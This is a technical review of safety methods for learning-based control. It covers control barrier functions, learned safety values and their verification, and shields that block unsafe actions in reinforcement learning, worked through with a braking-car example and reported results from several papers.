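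Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that, for a system with no choice of action, the region is invariant exactly when h does not fall at the edge, so invariance does not depend on how h changes elsewhere. However, a controller that reacts only at the edge has to change its action abruptly, and Ames and colleagues warn that it may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. Some earlier papers instead never allowed h to fall. With h = d − v²/10, this rule would forbid the car to coast toward the wall even from a kilometre away.

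The function α makes the required braking increase gradually as the car approaches the wall. With κ = 0.5 per second, a car at 20 m/s and 100 m from the wall has h = 60, so h may fall at up to 30 m/s. Coasting lowers h at 20 m/s, which is allowed. At the same speed but 60 m from the wall, h may fall at no more than 10 m/s, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 40 m, it must brake at the full 5 m/s².

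### Testing candidates on the braking car

When the car brakes with deceleration a, its distance d falls at the rate v and its speed v falls at the rate a. These two rates determine the rate of change of any candidate for h.

| Candidate | Rate of change | Highest possible rate (a = 5 m/s²) | Speeds at which the condition holds at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | −v | −v | only when stopped |
| d − 2v | −v + 2a | 10 − v | up to 10 m/s |
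| d − v²/10 | −v + va/5 | 0 | all |

The plain distance d fails because its rate of change does not contain a. Braking changes the speed directly but changes the distance only through the speed. Control engineers say such a function has a *high relative degree*.

The candidate d − 2v expresses the two-second rule, under which drivers stay at least two seconds behind whatever is ahead. With this candidate, braking does affect the rate of change, but not always enough to keep the car in the region. At 15 m/s and 30 m from the wall, h is 0 and still falls by 5 m/s under full braking, so the car leaves the region even though it can stop in 22.5 m. At higher speeds the region contains doomed states. At 30 m/s it includes a distance of 60 m, from which a car under full braking hits the wall at about 17 m/s. With a speed limit of 10 m/s the rule would be a valid barrier function, but it would require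 20 m at that speed when the car can stop in 10 m.

If the brakes had no limit, d − 2v would be valid at every speed. So and colleagues observe that many papers on barrier functions ignore such limits, even though these limits make valid functions hard to find. They analyse the general form cd − v, where c = 1/2 gives the two-second rule. With limited acceleration, the only valid choice is c = 0, which forbids any movement toward the wall.

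Cruise control uses a similar rule. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) sets h to the distance to the car ahead minus 1.8 seconds times the speed. This is the "half the speedometer" rule, which requires 50 m at 100 km/h. The distance now shrinks only at the difference between the two cars' speeds. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² and the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the condition holds at the edge as long as this difference is at most 9 m/s. For larger differences, *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes an earlier remedy, which is to also subtract from h the distance lost while the car brakes fully to match the speed of the car ahead. For a wall, that distance is v²/10.

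The candidate d − v²/10 passes. Full braking keeps it constant, so the condition holds at every speed and for every choice of α.

### The worst future margin as a barrier function

The term v²/10 comes from solving the car's equations of motion, which is not possible for most machines. So and colleagues start from a policy instead. For a fixed policy, let V(x) be the smallest margin that occurs from state x onward, which is the policy's safety value. Their theorem states that V is a barrier function, whatever the policy. The proof rests on two facts:

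- V(x) is never larger than the present margin, because the present moment counts too. V is therefore negative in every failed state.
- V never falls while the policy is in control. As time passes, the future contains fewer moments, and the minimum over fewer moments cannot be smaller.

The policy's own action therefore gives V a rate of change of at least 0. Wherever V is zero or more, −α(V) is at most 0, so at least one action, the policy's own, satisfies the barrier condition.

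For the gentle task policy, V is d − v²/5. When the car is 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, V is 20 m. One second later the car is 81.25 m from the wall at 17.5 m/s, and V is still 20 m. A worse policy also supplies a valid barrier function, but with a smaller region. If the policy never brakes, the region contains only cars that are not approaching the wall.

The theorem needs V to be differentiable, since the barrier condition refers to its rate of change. But a policy's safety value often has kinks, for example where a small change in a robot's starting position changes which of two obstacles it passes more closely. The result by So and colleagues is derived from an equation that V satisfies only in the *viscosity sense*, a definition of a solution that allows kinks, but their definition of a barrier function does not allow them. V can even jump if the policy swerves left from one state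 and right from a neighboring state. The discrete-time version avoids the problem because it involves no derivative. Since V(x) = min{margin(x), V(next state)}, V at the next state is at least V(x).

A controller that uses V needs a model of the system's dynamics to predict how each action would change V. He and colleagues remove this requirement by learning a function of both the state and the action, which in its simplest form equals min{margin(x), h(next state)}. The controller allows an action if the function is zero or more, so it needs no model while it runs. One version, trained by reinforcement learning, has no formal guarantee because its errors may be arbitrarily large. Another version learns from a controller already known to be safe, and it keeps its guarantee under small errors if the designer knows an upper limit on them.

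### Protecting other policies and enlarging the set

Any controller that starts in the policy's safe set and obeys the barrier condition for V stays in that set, even if it otherwise acts quite differently from the policy. A *safety filter* enforces the condition by changing a proposed action only when that action would break it. According to So and colleagues, a filter built on one policy's safety value protects at least that policy's safe set, whichever other policy proposes the actions. With the barrier function d − v²/5, for example, the filter would keep a car at least 80 m from the wall whenever it was moving at 20 m/s, even if the driver kept pressing the accelerator.

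The filtered controller may also be safe from states where the original policy was not, because it can choose stronger actions. So and colleagues therefore repeat the process:

1. Evaluate the policy to obtain its safety value.
2. Build a filter from this value.
3. Treat the filtered controller as the new policy and return to step 1.

With exact values, the safe set never shrinks from one round to the next. In the car example, suppose the filtered controller brakes fully wherever d − v²/5 is negative and at 2.5 m/s² elsewhere. A car that starts 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s brakes fully for 20 m and slows to about 14 m/s. Gentle braking is then just enough to stop it in the remaining 40 m. The same calculation shows that the car stops in time from every state with d ≥ v²/10, so the second evaluation already gives the best possible boundary.

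For a point that must stay between two positions and has limited acceleration, two rounds covered almost the whole best-possible set. Such fast progress isn't guaranteed in general. Although So and colleagues have no proof that the rounds converge to the best-possible set, they observed large gains within a few rounds.

They represent V with a neural network and train it on stretches of recorded runs, much as in λ-reachability. They discount during training but gradually reduce the discounting to zero, because a discounted value no longer satisfies the barrier condition.

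### Results on an F-16 and a pair of drones

So and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 16 state variables, far too many for a grid. The jet had to stay within a range of altitudes while an adversarial policy commanded a nose-first dive into the ground. They compared the method with several others, including two earlier ways of training neural barrier functions, a handwritten candidate barrier function that ignores control limits, and a planner that looks a fixed time ahead. Their filter kept the jet safe from a much larger set of starting states than any of the other methods did. The comparison covers only a two-dimensional slice of the 16-dimensional space, so it shows little about the rest.

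The second large test had two simulated quadcopters with 12 state variables between them. They had to stay within radio range of each other and avoid a moving obstacle that could fly faster than they could. The original policy flew them in a circle and ignored both rules. After two rounds, the share of unsafe starting states had dropped from high to almost zero, 90% below that of the next best method. Some of the sampled states may have led to a violation whatever the quadcopters did, so even a perfect filter might not have reached zero.

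The team then repeated the task with two real drones, using Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, as the obstacle. The filtered drones avoided Spot and stayed in range. The paper presents this in pictures and a video but reports no failure rate, so the test shows that the filter can run on real hardware but doesn't establish how reliable it is.

### Training from guessed safe states

Earlier methods train a network to satisfy the barrier condition directly. They penalise the network when its output is positive at a failed state, or when no action at a sampled state makes the output change at a good enough rate. With these penalties alone, the network can classify every state as unsafe, as a binary critic can. The functions that So and colleagues construct classify every state as unsafe and still have a training loss of zero.

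The usual fix is to add a third penalty for negative outputs at states the designer has declared safe. If the declared set contains doomed states, no function can bring all three penalties to zero, and the trained network will break the barrier condition somewhere. If the declared set is too small, a valid function exists, but its safe region may also be small.

Some designers declare a state safe if the policy survives from it for a fixed number of steps. In the car example, a two-second test at 20 m/s would accept a car 45 m from the wall under a policy that never brakes. It would also accept a car 39 m from the wall under full braking, although that car hits the wall after about 3.4 seconds. Ideally, the designer would declare the best-possible safe set, but a designer who had computed that set by reachability analysis would already have a barrier function and would not need to train one.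 With training on a policy's worst margins, the designer doesn't have to guess which states are safe, because the policy's runs determine which states count as safe.

*VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) aims for the best-possible set and gets its labels from a search. In the systems it considers, the rate of change of the safety value depends linearly on the controls, so some extreme setting is always among the best choices. For the car, the search only needs to consider full braking and full acceleration. The method tries sequences of extreme settings from scattered states and records the highest minimum margin it finds for each state. It then trains a network on these labels and the safety value equation.

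With M extreme settings and K steps, there are Mᴷ sequences, so for larger problems the search keeps only the most promising ones. If the search misses the best sequence, the label is too low, which is conservative. Searching too few steps ahead can make the label too high, which causes false-safe errors.

Derajić and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated systems with up to 13 state variables. From each sampled state, they ran a controller that followed the learned function and checked whether the system stayed safe. The table shows six of the systems, with results averaged over the training runs in which the network classified any states as safe. The "equation alone" column is for networks trained without labels.

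| System | State variables | False-safe rate, equation alone | False-safe rate, VertexCBF | Share of rejected states that were safe, VertexCBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 100% | 0.00% | 1.11% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 88.14% | 0.16% | 2.64% |
| Landing rocket | 7 | 76.45% | 1.17% | 5.95% |
| Body of a four-legged robot | 9 | 99.98% | 0.07% | 3.14% |
| Underwater vehicle | 12 | 22.24% | 1.00% | 2.27% |
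| Quadrotor | 13 | 5.75% | 1.07% | 10.10% |

The labels make a large difference, but on several systems about 1% of the states that the network classifies as safe still lead to failure. Derajić and colleagues say that their method has no formal guarantee. In ten trials with a real robot, pedestrians deliberately stepped into its path, and the robot avoided them all. The barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, which the team attributes to tyre slip, delays and noisy sensing. This didn't lead to a collision because the team had trained the network with radii a few centimetres larger than the real ones.

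### Why a learned barrier function needs checking

The invariance proof requires the condition to hold everywhere in the region, so a single state at the edge where it fails can let the system out. The theorem from So and colleagues is correct, but it applies to the exact V, and the network only approximates V. They therefore stress that they cannot claim any safety guarantee for a learned function until someone verifies it.

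A learned function with accurate values can also fail the barrier condition, because the condition depends on the function's slopes. Suppose a network has learned d − v²/10 to within 10 cm, but with a ripple of 0.1·sin(20d). The slope of the ripple is as large as 2, so at 20 m/s the learned function can fall at up to 40 m/s under full braking, while the true one stays constant. The learned function therefore fails the condition, even though its boundary is off by at most 10 cm.

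A barrier function represented by a ReLU network can be checked exactly. The network divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) checks only the pieces that the boundary passes through, using an optimiser to search each one for a boundary state where no available action can stop h from falling. The function has no single slope where pieces meet, so the method checks these intersections separately with a generalised form of Nagumo's theorem.

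The difficulty is the number of pieces. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives an upper limit of 2ᴺ for a network with N neurons. For three layers of 256 neurons each, the size that So and colleagues used with a different activation function, the limit is about 10²³¹. The boundary usually crosses far fewer pieces, but the 2023 paper leaves larger systems and deeper networks to future work.

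If the check fails, the designer can use the result to improve the function. *SEEV* (2024) combines training with exact verification and returns the states where the condition fails, either within a piece or at a kink, so that training can correct the function there. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) starts with an unproven candidate and uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to turn it into a provably safe function.

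Even a complete proof holds only for the model. If the car's brakes are 15% weaker than the model assumes, d − v²/10 falls at 3 m/s under full braking at 20 m/s, and the car needs 47 m to stop instead of 40. Taylor and colleagues changed the mass and electrical parameters of a simulated Segway by up to 15%, and a controller that relied on the old model no longer kept it safe. They then used repeated trials to learn the difference between the predicted and observed rates of change of h. Correcting for this difference restored safe behaviour in simulation and on a real Segway.

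### Provable barriers without checking a large network

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* avoids verifying a large network by computing the barrier function while the system runs. The designer first proves that a simple controller can keep the system inside a small base set near a resting point. A learned backup policy steers the system toward that set. To evaluate a state, the computer simulates the backup policy from that state for a fixed time and takes the smaller of two numbers: the smallest safety margin along the way, and a number that is zero or more only if the system ends inside the base set. If the result is zero or more, there is a safe route from that state to the base set, where the simple controller can keep the system safe permanently.

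This is also a policy's worst future margin, but it comes from a fresh simulation instead of a trained estimate. A badly trained backup policy shrinks the region but doesn't make it unsafe, so only the base set needs a proof. The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and exactly known, that the controller acts often enough, and that the system starts inside the region.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports no failures in 10,000 test episodes on each of two systems, a simple vehicle with three state variables and a quadrotor with ten. On one slice of the vehicle's state space, with a longer simulated time, the region covered 98.18% of the best-possible safe set. The quadrotor's learned backup policy recovered from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a handwritten one. Training the backup policy on one graphics processor took 14 minutes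 for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. Training the task policies took another 4.35 and 12.75 hours, respectively, which improves their performance but is not needed for safety. Each decision takes 0.34 milliseconds for the vehicle and 0.62 milliseconds for the quadrotor.

In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the learned filter easier to analyse by having it solve a small optimisation problem whose coefficients come from reinforcement learning. To certify the filter, one searches for the state and proposed action that would push the next state farthest out of the safe set. If the next state stays inside in this worst case, the set is invariant. The exact search is hard, but solving a simpler problem gives a bound that can be enough to prove invariance.

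The filter had no violations in simulated tests on three systems with two to four state variables. On the cart-pole with the strongest disturbance, an ordinary learned network broke the limits in 9.56% of steps, and a model-based filter stopped finding solutions. The learned filter also needed about 36 times less computation per step than the model-based one. But Yin and colleagues report no completed certificate for any of these systems, so the evidence for safety is the tests. A certificate would require the system's equations, although the filter runs without them. The certificate also assumes that the dynamics are linear, which the cart-pole's are not, and that the optimisation problem is solved exactly, while the fast version of the filter stops after a fixed number of iterations.

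Much larger proofs are possible for systems with a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies *monotone* systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. It also assumes that raising the variables of an unsafe state never makes it safe. Road traffic can fit this description, since adding cars to one road does not later reduce the number elsewhere.

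The car under full braking is also a monotone system if we measure closeness to the wall instead of distance from it. Being closer or faster never makes stopping easier. If the car can stop from 50 m at 20 m/s, it can also stop from any greater distance at any lower speed, so one test covers a whole region. Alavi and colleagues use the same property to divide the state space into boxes and check only extreme corners. They prove that a monotone system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier function, and they design a network that can represent only monotone functions.

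Under some assumptions about the boxes, the number of simulator queries grows linearly with the number of state variables, instead of exponentially. If the algorithm succeeds, its result is a formal proof. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659, on which competing methods ran out of memory or did not converge. Many systems are not monotone. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but a designer must find an embedding that does not make the boundary too conservative to use.

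## Shields that block actions in finite models

If a system's states and actions can all be listed, a computer can find the best possible boundary exactly and store it as a table. A *shield* uses this table to block every action that would cross the boundary. The shield makes no errors if the model of the system is correct, so most of the difficulties concern the model, which may be too large to list or only partly known.

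### Working backwards from failure

The computer first marks all failed states. It then marks every state where each available action leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until a round adds no new marks. This is Wang and Zhang's shrinking procedure applied to a finite list of states. The procedure always ends because every round but the last marks at least one more state.

Suppose the car moves at 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 m/s, and each second the controller either coasts or brakes at 5 m/s². When braking from 20 m/s, the car covers 17.5, 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 m in successive seconds. These are all multiples of 2.5 m, so a list of distances in steps of 2.5 m describes the car exactly. The table shows the shortest distance still unmarked after each round.

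| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 7.5 m | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 15 m/s | 12.5 m | 20 m | 22.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 17.5 m | 30 m | 37.5 m | 40 m |

The first round marks only cars that will hit the wall within a second. After the fourth round, the boundary reaches v²/10 at every speed v, and a fifth round changes nothing.

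The shield allows an action if it leads to an unmarked state. At 20 m/s, it therefore allows coasting at distances of 60 m or more. At shorter distances, down to 40 m, it allows only braking. Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, because otherwise the computer would have marked it.

### The water tank

An action often has several possible outcomes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. Starting from the failure states, the computer marks each state where every action has some permitted outcome that leads to a marked state. From the unmarked states, called the *winning region*, the controller can avoid failure whatever the environment does. The method doesn't use probabilities, so a one-in-a-million outcome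 counts as much as a likely one.

Their main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. If it opens at 94 litres, 6 litres may flow in before it can close again, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank in three seconds, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

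The three-second rule applies to a sequence of actions, so the water level alone can't show whether it has been violated. Each state in the game therefore includes both the water level and how long the valve has been in its current position, which gives 602 states in total. Computing the shield took less than a second.

A shield's model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent that uses screen images to play the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The shield's rules only cover when the submarine must surface, so the model only has to include the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers on board.

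The simplified model must include everything that the real system can do. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. For environments that fit the model, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and blocks no more than necessary. For each blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model where the action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove.

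### Allowed lists and overrides

A designer can place the shield before or after the agent's decision. An *allowed-list shield*, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. An *override shield*, which they call post-posed, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. At 50 m and 20 m/s, an allowed-list shield would offer the car's controller only braking. An override shield would let the controller choose coasting, then replace that choice with braking.

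An override shield works with any finished policy, even one trained without a shield. It can stay off wherever a solver has proved the policy safe, as in Corsi and colleagues' verification-guided shielding. An allowed-list shield needs an agent that can restrict its choice to the list. Both shields enforce the same boundary and can run during training, where they affect what the agent learns.

The override shield also needs a rule for choosing which safe action to substitute. The simplest rule uses one fixed safe action for each state, which may be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one. If none of them is safe, the shield executes a safe action that the agent did not list.

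### Probabilistic shields

In many random environments every action carries some risk, so the winning region is empty. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare probabilities. For each action, the computer calculates the lowest failure probability that is still achievable afterwards, assuming the safest possible choices from then on. If this number is the action's risk, the shield allows the action when

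s × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any available action).

The strictness s (δ in the paper) lies between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at s = 0 it blocks nothing. For values in between, it allows an action if its risk is at most 1/s times the lowest risk. For example, if three actions have risks of 0.01, 0.015 and 0.2, the shield allows an action only if s times its risk is at most 0.01.

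| Risk of the action | Product at s = 0.5 | Result | Product at s = 0.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | allowed | 0.009 | allowed |
| 0.015 | 0.0075 | allowed | 0.0135 | blocked |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | blocked | 0.18 | blocked |

The paper's formal definition of the threshold uses the ratio, and only the ratio fits the paper's statement that a higher value makes the shield stricter. The introduction instead describes the threshold as a limit on how much risk an action may add to the lowest possible risk. Under that rule, a limit of 0.5 would allow all three actions.

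The safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action available. But the amount of risk the rule allows varies widely between states. In a state where the lowest risk is 0.4, a strictness of 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 0.8. If some action has no risk, any strictness above 0 blocks every action that has any risk. On the road that is icy on 5% of days, a car 90 m from the wall at 20 m/s can stop even on ice if it brakes now. Coasting for a second would leave it 70 m away with a risk of 0.05, so the shield blocks coasting. At 60 m, braking now and coasting for a second both have a risk of 0.05, so the shield allows both.

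These risk values are accurate only if the agent makes the safest possible choices later, which the shield does not enforce. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to failure with high probability. They mention a more cautious version that calculates each action's risk under the worst later choices and blocks every action whose risk is above a fixed limit. This would give a true bound on the risk, but it could leave some states with no allowed action.

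The team tested the shield on Pac-Man, where failure means being caught by a ghost. They first learned from observation how the ghosts tend to move. A full model of the classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, because it records which dots have been eaten. The dots do not affect safety, so the team left them out, which reduced the number to about 10¹². To make the calculation feasible, they also looked only ten steps ahead and computed the risk from each ghost separately. The calculation for the largest maze still took about six hours. The table shows how many of 300 training games the agent won.

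| Maze size | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to keep three or four ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may make this worse. The safest route away from one ghost can lead towards another, so combining the separate results can underestimate the total risk.

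A shield can be useful even if it covers only some states. In a simulated warehouse where forklifts tend to collide near the exit, shielding only the crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% with no shield to 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight. Shielding more crossings had little further effect.

### A fixed limit on risk

A designer can also set the same risk limit for all states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a toolkit whose shield allows an action if its risk is at most this limit. If no action qualifies, the allowed-list version of the shield permits only the least risky ones. The user normally has to write the model, but the toolkit generates it for one family of grid worlds.

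In Pranger and Könighofer's first test, published in June 2026, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. On sloping tiles it slips north or south with probability 0.1. They trained agents without a shield and with shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, with five runs for each setup. The threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. As a rough guide, two slips in a row have a probability of 0.01 and three have a probability of 0.001, so the stricter threshold requires about one extra tile of distance.

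With either threshold, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but they fell throughout training.

Occasional falls are expected because the threshold limits the risk of each decision separately, and the shield's table does not record how much risk the agent has already taken. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 50 steps has about a 39% chance of failing, so a designer who wants at most one failure in 100 runs needs a threshold well below 0.01.

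The second test used a threshold of 0 and an opponent that patrolled the grid. In the model, the opponent could make any move, but in the test it followed a fixed route. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent, while the unshielded one kept getting caught. TempestPy still stores every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces.

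### Continuous states on a grid

Distance and speed vary continuously, so a designer who wants a finite model has to divide their values into cells. A cell counts as safe if the same action leads from every state in it only to safe cells. This rule is conservative, so it can label safe states as unsafe, and these errors can spread to other cells until none count as safe.

Suppose each cell covers 10 m of distance and 5 m/s of speed. The cell nearest the wall, with speeds below 5 m/s, includes a car 1 m away at 4.9 m/s. That car needs 2.4 m to stop, so the cell is unsafe. A car 10 m away at the same speed stops 7.6 m from the wall, which lies in the unsafe cell, so the next cell is unsafe too. The same argument applies to each cell farther out. Because stopped cars and slowly rolling cars share a cell, the grid classifies even a slow car a kilometre from the wall as unsafe.

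Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, describe the same effect for a point that circles an obstacle. To remedy it, they change the coordinates before drawing the grid. They represent the point by its angle and its distance from the centre, because that distance stays constant.

For the car, one can replace distance with d − v²/10. Full braking keeps this value constant, so a car with a non-negative value stays in the same row of cells until it stops. The boundary now lies on a grid line, and even coarse cells are enough.

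The table compares the ordinary and transformed grids for three systems: a satellite that must avoid several obstacles, a ball that must keep bouncing, and a cart that must keep its pole upright.

| System | Cells, ordinary grid | Cells, transformed grid | Time, ordinary grid | Time, transformed grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
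| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The bouncing ball benefits most because its total energy stays constant in free fall. The team described it by energy and velocity instead of height and velocity. When they used energy and height, the computer marked every cell unsafe, because a rising ball and a falling ball can have the same energy and height. They knew of no useful constant quantity for the cart-pole, so they ran three rounds of the backward computation on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the rough boundary and measured the pole's angular speed relative to that curve.

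Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues prove that a shield computed in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones if the computer finds every transition between cells. Their program only samples states in each cell, so it could miss a transition and make a false-safe error. An earlier method that guaranteed complete coverage took 41 hours for the bouncing ball on the ordinary grid, while sampling took 19 minutes.

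### Shields that learn their model during use

A designer may know the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates these probabilities while the agent trains. It counts the outcomes of each action, calculates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes.

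A *robust* shield assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges, and an *optimistic* shield assumes the best. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

At first, a robust shield classifies almost every action as too risky because it has no data. If it blocked all of them, the agent would never collect the data needed to correct it. The algorithm therefore bypasses the shield on a random 5% of steps and picks from all actions, so the agent can enter unsafe states during training. In two of the five test environments, the agent failed to find better routes when the shield also applied to its random steps.

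In most environments, the learned shield allowed about as many failures during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. But robust shields did not always produce the safest final policy. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent settled early on a mediocre route. Frequent visits narrowed the ranges along that route, so it looked safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried, and the shield kept the agent on it. The final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, even though the shield's limit was 5% for each decision.

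How far ahead the shield looks can matter even more. In the Crossroads task, the agent picks one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can end in failure. In the Gravity task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows the final policy's failure rate and, for Gravity, its average reward.

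| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads, failures | Gravity, failures | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

In Crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than one that looked 6 steps ahead. In Gravity, each increase in how far the shield looked ahead made the agent safer but lowered its reward. No single update interval was best for all tasks. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 lowered the failure rate in Gravity from 8.2% to 0% but raised it in the aircraft task from 7.0% to 12.9%.

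### Decision trees drawn from a shield

A shield's table can have hundreds of thousands of entries, and none of them tells an operator why an action is forbidden. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in June, turn the table into decision trees. They start by sorting the states into four groups according to a fixed risk threshold:

- *Safe*: every action stays within the threshold.
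- *Critical*: some actions stay within it and others do not.
- *Dangerous*: every action exceeds it, but nothing has failed yet.
- *Unsafe*: the system has already failed.

At 20 m/s on the sometimes icy road, with a threshold of 0.01, the car's state is safe at 100 m or more, because the car can coast for a second and still stop on ice. Between 80 and 100 m the state is critical, because the car must brake immediately to be sure of stopping. Below 80 m the state is dangerous.

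The explanation has three levels. The first is a tree that assigns a state to one of the four groups. The second shows which actions the shield allows there. The third lists the most likely ways a forbidden action leads to failure, until their combined probability reaches the threshold.

In the paper's introductory example, a car is 4 m behind an obstacle. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. The second allows only braking because the distance is below 5 m. The third shows that keeping speed would reduce the gap to 2 m, where even braking would end in a collision.

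Rieder and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway where the car must keep 20 m away from other vehicles. The table lists the size of the shield's table alongside the number of nodes in each tree.

| Highway | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for everything | First-level tree | Second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
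| 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the last row, just under 70 nodes for the first-level tree and 36 for the second.

The first-level tree puts every state of the model in the correct group, so the reduction in size causes no errors at this level. The second-level trees are small partly because each covers only one leaf of the first tree. An operator needs only the tree for the current situation, but some of these trees are still hard to read. One tree for the two-lane highway with variable speed has 81 nodes.

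Keeping a decision tree small depends on choosing the right quantities to test. Rieder and colleagues supplied quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the distance that would remain after braking. Their three-lane tree is large because the car can sometimes escape into another lane. They note that a test designed for those cases would make the tree much smaller, but someone has to devise that test. Using coordinates that suit the grid also reduces tree size. When Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues converted their bouncing-ball shields into trees, the tree for the ordinary grid needed 940 nodes and the tree for the transformed grid needed 49.

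A tree that copies a shield exactly also copies the errors in the shield's model. Shielded agents on the three-lane highway with variable speed crashed a few times during training because the model did not match the simulator perfectly. Rieder and colleagues measure readability by tree size and leave a study with human users to future work.

### What a simpler description leaves out

Sorting states into four groups already discards information. On the sometimes icy road, at 20 m/s, a car 60 m from the wall has a 5% risk of crashing and a car 30 m away is certain to crash. Both are in the dangerous group, so an operator who sees only the group cannot tell whether there is still time to act.

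Rules can also come from the task policy, but they then describe what the policy does, which may be unsafe. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to cross a small grid with lava, recorded its actions, and fitted short rules that predict each action from the squares next to and in front of the agent. The agent reached its goal in 97% of episodes. The rules predicted with 80% accuracy whether it would turn or move forward, and with 84% accuracy whether it would turn left or right.

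One rule is that the agent turns when lava is directly ahead. The agent did so in 99% of such cases and moved into the lava in the other 1%. A reader who sees only the rule would miss these failures. McCarthy and colleagues suggest using such rules as constraints on the agent, which would have prevented these deaths. One-step rules are enough here, as in Particle World, because the agent has no momentum.

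Shortening a safety boundary by maximising accuracy is also risky. If every combination of distance up to 100 m and speed up to 20 m/s is equally likely, the most accurate rule that uses only distance is "safe from 10 m", which is correct for 90% of states. However, it classifies a car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s as safe, even though the car would hit the wall at about 17 m/s under full braking. The rule "safe from 40 m" is correct for only 73% of states, but its only errors are safe states classified as unsafe. The rule "safe if the distance exceeds the stopping distance" is just as short and makes no errors, but its user has to know the stopping distance.

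## Switching controllers and correcting actions in continuous control

A shield picks from a finite list of actions, but some actions are continuous, such as how far a driver presses a brake pedal. A safety filter for continuous actions can either switch to a backup controller near the boundary or adjust the requested action. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that running a filter takes little computation once its barrier function or safety value has been found.

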